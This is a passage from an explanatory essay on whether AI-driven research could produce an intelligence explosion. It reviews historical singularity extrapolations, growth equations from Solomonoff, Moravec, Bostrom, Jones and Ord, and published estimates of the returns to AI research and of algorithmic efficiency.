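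If the economy were approaching this kind of singularity, productivity growth should be rising and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%. Nordhaus derived six such predictions. In the post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of them and fit the other two. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100.

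The tests are more useful than another fitted curve because each could fail separately, and most did. But they concern the effects of information technology on the whole economy. AI research is a small part of it, so research could accelerate for some time before national productivity or the capital share changed noticeably.

### Lists of paradigm shifts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his "law of accelerating returns" on a much broader history, from biological evolution to computers. He argued that each stage of evolution produces better methods, which help create the next stage. He also argued that people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more effective.

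In Kurzweil's model, as Sandberg describes it, knowledge grows in proportion to itself while computing resources grow exponentially on their own, and the result is double exponential growth. Sandberg sees no clear reason why those resources should grow independently of knowledge. If knowledge increased them too, the same equations would produce a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil tentatively ruled that out because he thought infinite information unlikely, so the shape of his curve depends partly on that judgement.

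Kurzweil's evidence was a list of turning points that the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled from a variety of sources. Modis had assumed that the less time passes before the next turning point, the bigger the jump in complexity. He found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up, which implied that change would soon begin to slow. Kurzweil plotted the same events and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Modis objected to Kurzweil's methods and to the assumption that technological growth in general is accelerating. He also questioned whether the data points were independent.

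A more basic problem is that somebody has to choose the events, and people know more about recent times and find recent events more dramatic. Suppose a historian lists five great changes from the past hundred years, five from the nine hundred years before that, and five from the nine thousand years before that. The gaps between events shrink towards the present, and a curve fitted to them puts a singularity soon after the list was written. A historian who chose events the same way in 1700 would have predicted a singularity in the eighteenth century.

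Small samples make extrapolations from historical milestones even less reliable. One formula that Sandberg cites, for "mindsteps" in human thought, converges on 2053 from only five data points. Population and output figures at least do not depend on which events people found memorable.

### Ancient data and circular reasoning

Those figures have a weakness too, because nobody measured the output of the ancient world. Hanson took most of his from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). After 1820, faster population growth went together with higher income per person, and De Long used this relationship to estimate income in earlier years from estimates of population growth. That makes sense only if people were poor enough for income to determine how fast their numbers grew. Kremer's model makes a similar assumption, so the output series can't be used as an independent test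 of the model.

The circularity has a limited effect on the estimates. De Long also provides a version in which income per person stays constant until 1500. World output in the two versions differs by about 5% in the year 1 and by less than 30% in 1300. These differences are small compared with the growth in population, which increased more than 40-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 1.

De Long also multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods. This adjustment raises the growth in world output over the twentieth century from 19-fold to 37-fold. Hanson used the adjusted series, so his short doubling time for the industrial era depends partly on that factor of four.

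The population estimates are a bigger worry. Ben Garfinkel reviewed them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological data and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. A single acceleration around the industrial revolution was at least as consistent with the evidence.

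In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the ancient figures were very unreliable. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could hide or create an acceleration. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before that date and about every 1,140 years between then and 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times as large, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed. But Christiano thought removing bad data mostly left the question open. The figures since 1500 are better and show clear acceleration, which three separate exponentials fit badly.

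Roodman, in another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. The curve can reach infinity even if the growth rate doesn't rise in exact proportion to output. Roodman's own fit, in which the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, is enough. He also argued that separate eras don't rule out an explosion, since Hanson's model has separate eras and predicts one. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these might all be over.

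Garfinkel's criticism is strongest against the claim that one law governed growth over the past twelve thousand years. It is much weaker against the evidence that growth accelerated over the past five hundred, which doesn't depend on guesses about the Stone Age.

### From people to AI

World output accelerated for millennia, but income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the past 150 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains this change by the fall in birth rates. As people became richer, they began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people who could produce new ideas. AI could restore that link, because higher output could pay for more chips, which could run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. On this account, the recent slowdown is not evidence against an explosion driven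 by AI, because it came from people choosing to have fewer children, a choice AI systems don't face.

We also can't infer from the old curves how strong the repaired loop would be. Roodman's power of 0.55 combines the effects of crop yields, birth rates and human inventiveness. History contains no example of the loop behind a software intelligence explosion. Roodman calls AI the most plausible route to another explosion, but he used no data on AI to arrive at 2047.

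Sandberg thought that such data could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. The fitted curves assume that a singularity would come from a large process already under way, whereas Good's mechanism starts only once machines can design better machines. The historical record does show that growth rates can change, since for most of history the economy grew far more slowly than today's few per cent a year. Sandberg recommended looking for signs of a future acceleration in feedback loops whose returns increase with scale, because even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth in a growth model.

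## When does a self-improving process run away, and when does it fade?

Before anyone can look for increasing returns, the phrase needs an exact meaning. Most modellers start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which the level of technology, A, rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so the speed doubles if p is 1 and quadruples if p is 2.

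The percentage growth rate is the speed divided by the level, or kA^(p − 1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1 (exponential growth), and rises if p is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 10th doubling | Time until A is infinite |
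|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 22.6 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 6.4 months | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.50 times | 17 hours | 2 years |

Von Foerster's population curve has a p of about 2, and Roodman's fit to world output has a p of 1.55.

As p falls towards 1, the singularity arrives later, but it disappears only when p reaches 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) set k and the starting level to 1 and found that the singularity arrives at time 1/(p − 1), which is 1 for an exponent of 2, 10 for 1.1 and 100 for 1.01.

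When p is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = 0.5, A eventually grows like the square of time, and with p = −1, like the square root of time. For A to level off, the model needs a ceiling K, as in dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where growth starts out exponential and slows toward zero as A approaches K. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns also has a ceiling.

Some economists have argued that only p = 1 is plausible, because knowledge would become infinite at a definite future date if p were higher, and must have started from zero at a definite past date if p were lower. Sandberg replies that a simplified model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time.

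### Solomonoff's growing research community

The toy model that Ord retells, in which researchers speed up along with their computers, simplifies the one in the original essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let the number of researchers grow instead. Let N be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with N = 1 when machines first begin to join it. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI. Then

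dN/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × N

The first equation gives the rate at which money adds machines to the community. The second makes the percentage growth rate of x proportional to the size of the community. In 1985 computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, so Solomonoff set a to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the doubling time to two years.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves aN dN = R dx. Adding up both sides from the starting point gives a(N² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Substituting this back into the first equation leaves N as the only unknown:

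dN/dt = R + a(N² − 1)/2

Once N is large, the N² term dominates and the equation behaves like the case p = 2, so any positive rate of spending makes N infinite in finite time. At R = 1, where a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes 4.5 years. It takes 11.0 years at R = 0.1 and 21.4 years at R = 0.01. (Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, which Sandberg repeats, but integrating the equation from N = 1 gives the slightly lower figures.) Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the singularity take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from feedback rather than spending.

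The growth is also very uneven. When R = 0.1, the machines take 5.3 years to match the human community. The combined community reaches ten times its original size after nearly ten years, and a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would then correspond to R = 0.1, which puts the start in 2025 and the infinity in 2036. He thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, though he didn't expect a literal infinity. Growth of that size requires the equation to hold until a few weeks before the infinity.

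Solomonoff also assumed that each doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same amount of research as the last, and he knew this assumption was critical. Past doublings had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting undiscovered technologies to continue the trend was a matter of faith.

### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

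Moravec (1999) had earlier tried to turn Vinge's essay into equations that included both human and machine research. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, every extra unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed V by the same factor. People add knowledge at a steady pace, so V would grow exponentially without help from machines. Computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed. When both contribute, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0.

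This solution gives very little warning. Machines add as much knowledge as people only when V reaches 1, exactly one ordinary doubling time before the singularity. If computers had been doubling in speed every two years, the singularity would be two years away at that point, and about thirteen years away when machines contribute 1% as much as people. At that earlier point, the growth of V still looks almost perfectly exponential.

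Moravec considered his assumption about knowledge and speed "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he assumed instead that speed rose only with the square of knowledge, his model still produced a singularity. When speed rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential instead.

He later found a case in between. If the speed of progress is x(1 + log x), growth is double exponential and never reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil defended the milder formula, arguing that doubling the number of internet users serves twice as many people but raises the network's value to each of them only logarithmically. He found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 in theory. But his example concerns a network's value to its users, and research teams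 might gain more or less from growing.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the same question in words. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes on the book for an online reading group, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. After what Bostrom called the "crossover", most of the effort comes from the system itself, so making it more intelligent also increases the effort going into its improvement. He expected recalcitrance to stay the same or fall around the human level, for example because a machine might quickly become more capable by reading everything on the internet. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between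 minutes and a few years.

Grace found the case too weak, arguing that a machine would probably have used easy sources of improvement, such as reading the internet, before reaching the human level. That was a good guess, since developers now train language models on huge amounts of internet text from the outset. Grace also doubted that a single project would soon supply most of its own inputs. The feedback matters only if the tool does a large share of the work that improves it. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

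The ratio is hard to test because neither of its parts has a unit, but a modeller can still try different assumptions about how each part changes. If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence too. The two then nearly cancel, so intelligence rises by about the same amount each year and there is no explosion. Benthall writes that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance, but Grace's notes show that Bostrom expected it for several paths, including better diets and the internet, though he thought recalcitrance was likely to decline during a takeoff driven by AI.

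Benthall supports the objection with an analysis of prediction, which any intelligent system must do well. A system that updates its beliefs from data can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, though it has no intelligent way to choose them before seeing any data.
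- It can collect better data, which depends on the outside world.

Benthall infers that a system cannot get far by rewriting its own algorithms. But a limit matters only if it is near, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far away these limits are. The gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2019 show that there was a lot of room for improvement in 2015. AI researchers can also give a successor a different architecture, which changes the assumptions it starts from. Benthall concedes that the argument is not decisive.

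### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

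Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", reinvestment brings only logarithmic returns. For example, a system that invests 1,000 units of work and gains the natural logarithm of that amount gets 6.908 units. If it reinvests that gain along with the original work, it gets 6.915 units, and a third round gives the same result to three decimal places. In the "combustion", AI improves within an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth gradually speeds up to a new exponential rate. In the "explosion", a system can quickly reinvest in faster hardware and better algorithms, whereas no human society could upgrade its members' brains this way.

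Each possibility has some historical support. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, which resembles the fizzle. But Intel's chips improved exponentially, and faster than its research spending rose. Yudkowsky also argues that human evolution didn't need exponentially longer periods for each major cognitive advance. He concludes that there is no "single Grand Growth Rule" and that researchers should model the causes behind each curve. He leaves building such a model as an open problem.

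The reactor analogy can mislead because a constant multiplication factor above one produces only exponential growth, with the same percentage increase in every round. For growth to be faster than exponential, the factor must rise or the rounds must get shorter.

### The model that economists use now

Recent models separate the number of researchers from the difficulty of the research. They adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As Ord presents it, with some letters changed, it is

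dA/dt = d × L^q × A^(1 − b)

Here L is research labour and d is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent q, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If q is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, d × L^q × A^(−b), so with a fixed research staff, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^b.

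With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows. To keep A growing at a steady percentage, L^q must rise as fast as A^b, which means that A grows at q/b times the rate of L. The ratio q/b is called the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. In Jones's model, technology can improve exponentially even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers also grows exponentially.

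AI changes the model because software can supply the researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, and that A measures algorithmic efficiency. Software that is twice as efficient allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = d × (CA)^q × A^(1 − b) = (d × C^q) × A^(1 + q − b)

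This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with k = d × C^q and p = 1 + q − b. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when q is greater than b, that is, when r is above 1, so r = 1 separates acceleration from slowdown.

The number of chips appears only in k, not in p, so a one-time purchase of more chips speeds up progress but can't turn a fading process into an accelerating one.

The value of r shows whether progress will accelerate but not how sharply. If q = 1 and b = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If q = 0.4 and b = 0.2, r is again 2 but p is only 1.2. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the singularity arrives after 3.4 years in the first case and 7.7 years in the second. A forecaster who knows r also needs an estimate of q or b to predict the pace.

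These terms also make Benthall's objection easier to judge. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and with no duplication r is 0.5. If recalcitrance is constant, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, which gives r = 1 and exponential growth. Rising difficulty therefore rules out acceleration only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the last. The dispute is about the size of r, which economists try to estimate from past research.

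The derivation assumes that labour is the only scarce input, although AI researchers also need chips for experiments. It also assumes that all the researchers are AI systems and that r stays constant as A rises. That last assumption would fail if algorithmic improvements got harder near a physical limit, and p would then fall as A rose.

Ord's complaint that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence applies to the step L = CA. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that sped up progress more. But this holds only if extra copies speed up research as much as the equation assumes.

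In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything, while people exchange ideas slowly through speech. In Jones's equation, that would correspond to a q above 1. Economists usually set q at 1 or lower because people in large groups duplicate work, but AIs doing research may not have exactly the same problem.

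### A test for infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A), the speed of progress at each level. The time needed to rise by a small amount is that amount divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

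t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at time t* if the integral is finite and the speed never falls to zero before then. If the integral is infinite, A never reaches infinity, however fast it grows.

If f(A) = A log A, A grows as a double exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if A starts at 2 and first doubles in one year, n doublings take log₂(n + 1) years, which increases without limit as n grows.

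If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, the first four doublings take 1, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10 of a year. The times for all the doublings add up to exactly two years, so there is a singularity. Over the first few doublings, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the two curves apart.

Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number. This is close to Kurzweil's argument about networks. But duplicated work or harder problems could easily change that relationship, so in these equations growth that accelerates without reaching infinity in finite time is a narrow special case.

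The test also limits what measurements can prove, because its integral depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity and researchers can observe only part of that range. Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A modeller who assumes the power law would infer a hyperbola, but if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A follows the curve e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Ord treats accelerating growth as weak evidence for a singularity.

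### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these equations assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone makes it. But a better training method has no effect on the number or quality of AI researchers until a company has trained and deployed a new model. Ord's generation time measures this delay. He includes it by letting A rise in separate jumps, one per round, and tracking how long each round takes.

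The table compares five processes that start at A = 1 with a first round of twelve months.

| Length of rounds | Effect of each round | A after 21 months | A after 2 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months each | Doubles A | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 12 months each | Multiplies A by 2, then 4, 16, 256 and so on | 2 | 8 | About 10³⁰⁸ |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on | Doubles A | 8 | Infinite | No value |
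| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on | Adds 1 to A | 4 | Infinite | No value |
| 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then 1 month each | Doubles A | 8 | 32 | About 10³⁰ |

In the second row, the gains are so large that A has more than 300 digits after ten years, but it is still finite because there have been only ten rounds, each with a finite gain. The fourth row has the smallest gains, yet it contains a singularity because infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that A eventually passes every level.

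The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their lengths approach zero but add up to infinity, so there is no singularity.

This makes the two infinities in the table look much less realistic. By the thirtieth round, a system would have about six hundredths of a second to design, build and deploy its successor. In the fourth row, A has reached only 31 by then.

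Generation time also explains why doubling time is a poor guide to whether a singularity will occur. In the second row, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each year contains more doublings than the last, while the generation time stays at twelve months. Similarly, if p is above 1 in Jones's equation but rounds have a fixed length, A grows double exponentially without reaching a singularity. Whether growth accelerates still depends on whether r is above 1.

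The Chicago reactor shows how much the delay matters even in a process that never becomes singular. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. According to Yudkowsky, it was that slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, far too fast for Fermi's team to control by hand.

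Loops in AI research vary widely in length. In Ord's examples, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stayed the same. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of the whole process could approach zero.

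If rounds have a minimum length, as in the last row of the table, he expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. It finally slows as A approaches a ceiling. This forecast assumes that each round multiplies A by about the same factor. If that factor rose, the growth rate could keep climbing after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

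The practical difference between a singularity and very fast growth may be small. In the last row, A doubles every month instead of every year, so it grows about 4,000-fold annually. Ord also points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace, even without a singularity.

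## Do the returns to AI research outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas?

Jones's equation can be used to estimate r from historical data. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For AI, that means dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If r is above 1 and AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep speeding up.

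### A worked example

The economist Karthik Tadepalli puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 a year and the growth of staff at leading AI companies at 0.86. In Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both figures are natural logarithms of the yearly multiplication factor, so efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. Then

r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

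Each doubling of cumulative research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. If staff had grown 2.6-fold a year, the gain from each doubling would have been less than twofold.

The r of 0.86 is based on headcount alone, although researchers also use chips for experiments. When Tadepalli includes experiment compute, research input grows at 1.15 a year, which would lower r to 0.80. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give an r of 4.4. AI companies learn from one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so it isn't obvious whose headcount belongs in the calculation.

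Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Research input may therefore be growing much faster now than in the years the efficiency data cover.

### The published estimates

In *Estimating idea production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess, where they could compare software improvements with the effort behind them. They found an r of 0.83, which would mean progress slows down.

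A year later, the research organisation Forethought published a more optimistic estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They compared how quickly efficiency doubles in several fields of software with the growth of research input, and estimated a range of 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used evidence from computer vision and settled on 1.2. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

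The table uses the ranges that Tadepalli compiled. The last column shows what each value of r would mean if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, without duplicating any work, and the first doubling of efficiency took one year.

| Estimate | Evidence | r | Range | Length of the 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 3.6 years |
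| Worked example above | Four pooled efficiency estimates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 4 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 3 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 19 days |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1–4 | 1 year to 3 days |

Davidson and Houlden also simulated how large and fast an explosion would be, varying the initial boost from automating research, the distance to the limits of software, and r. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means as much as hardware and software together have recently produced in a year. In a chart in Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms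 cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the curves shoot upward within five to eight months of full automation if r is above 1, but rise slowly all year if it is below 1.

These estimates don't settle the question. All but one of the ranges include 1, and the exception, for language models, starts at 1.07. The estimates of 1.2 and 1.26 are close, but both come from computer vision, so their agreement is less reassuring. Chess programs and image classifiers are also much narrower than a system that could do AI research.

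A bigger problem is that companies added researchers, chips and data at the same time, each at a fairly steady rate, so a statistician can't tell how much of the progress each one produced. If chips produced some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers, the estimate for research labour is too high. It's hard to see how more observations of the same kind could separate the inputs, which supports the call for experiments in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

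### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The numerator, the growth rate of efficiency, is even less certain. Tadepalli finds that learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually compare many AI models, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra computation, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure productivity similarly, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain. Any mistake about computation therefore carries over into the estimate for algorithms.

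Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or annual gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. They measured progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not in the later stages, which now contribute a great deal to what models can do.

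Benchmarks capture more of those later gains, but most become too easy within months or years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, therefore combines many benchmarks into one capability index, so that even models with no test in common can be compared. The paper then uses leading models' scores and data on their training compute to separate the contribution of software from that of compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

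Another approach, used by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) in *The price of progress*, is to track the cost of running an openly available model that reaches a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, this cost fell 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli gives this estimate the most weight because the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on the cost of running models, while most other estimates concern the cost of training them. But the estimate covers only a small set of models over a short period.

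The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to retrain old designs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, training models with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the size of the largest training runs.

The table lists the annual gains from these methods, along with an estimate from Ho (2026) for all stages of development. The last column divides each growth rate by the same figure for research staff, 0.86.

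| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained models, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Retrained models, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Retrained models, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining of 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Price of running models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Capability scale from many benchmarks | 6-fold | 2.1 |
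| All stages of development | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Tadepalli gets 0.92 by averaging four growth rates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. One gives an r near 0.1 and the others give values above 1, so the average depends heavily on the weight given to the low one.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithmic gain. The price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. But those falls also reflect cheaper chips, changes in what companies charge, and spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. The last of these shifts costs from running a model to training it, so it isn't purely a gain in efficiency.

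Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are compared. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* bases its very high estimate on how quickly later models reach the same capability with less compute. A critic replied that a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. A newer model can easily be more efficient than these, but that is little evidence of how fast the best algorithms are improving, which is the rate needed to estimate r.

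Outsiders also have to guess how much compute went into recent models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

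Suppose outsiders estimate that a new model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it actually used 10²⁶. If their figure for its predecessor is correct, they miss a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. But if they overestimated both models by the same factor, the errors cancel and their estimate of the growth rate is correct. Kaplan's correction therefore raises the estimated rate only if the overestimates have grown over time. That seems plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues say compute data have been scarce since 2024.

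Even a perfectly measured historical rate might be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms, more compute or both could be responsible.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

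Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two of the most important changes. In 2017 and 2018 developers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In 2022 they made a one-time gain by correcting a mistaken rule for how large to make a model with a given amount of compute.

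A software intelligence explosion would take place on a roughly fixed stock of chips, but past gains from better algorithms may have depended partly on growing compute. Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one with 100,000 times as much compute. If companies discover the design and then build far larger models, a historian will credit the algorithm with most of a fourfold gain. The gain would have been much smaller without the extra compute, so the historical growth rate makes r look too high.

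Davidson thinks the error is small in the figures AI companies probably use, because they compare new algorithms with fairly recent ones. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the true gain is 2.5 times.

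That small correction reduces the logarithm of the gain, on which r depends, by about a quarter, so an r of 1.2 would drop to 0.9. The numbers are invented, so the real correction may not be this large, but when estimates are this close to 1, a small error can decide whether r is above or below 1. If companies make the comparison every few months, as Davidson suspects, compute grows less between measurements and the error is smaller than in academic estimates that cover a decade.

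Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 doesn't increase capability any further, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. At that point, even a laboratory with many excellent AI researchers would need more chips to make progress.

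They also reply that researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept giving them larger training runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different ideas, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past gains at small scale would then understate what a determined search could find. This is a reasonable objection to an r of 0.1, but nobody has shown how much faster small-scale progress would be if the leading companies made it their priority.

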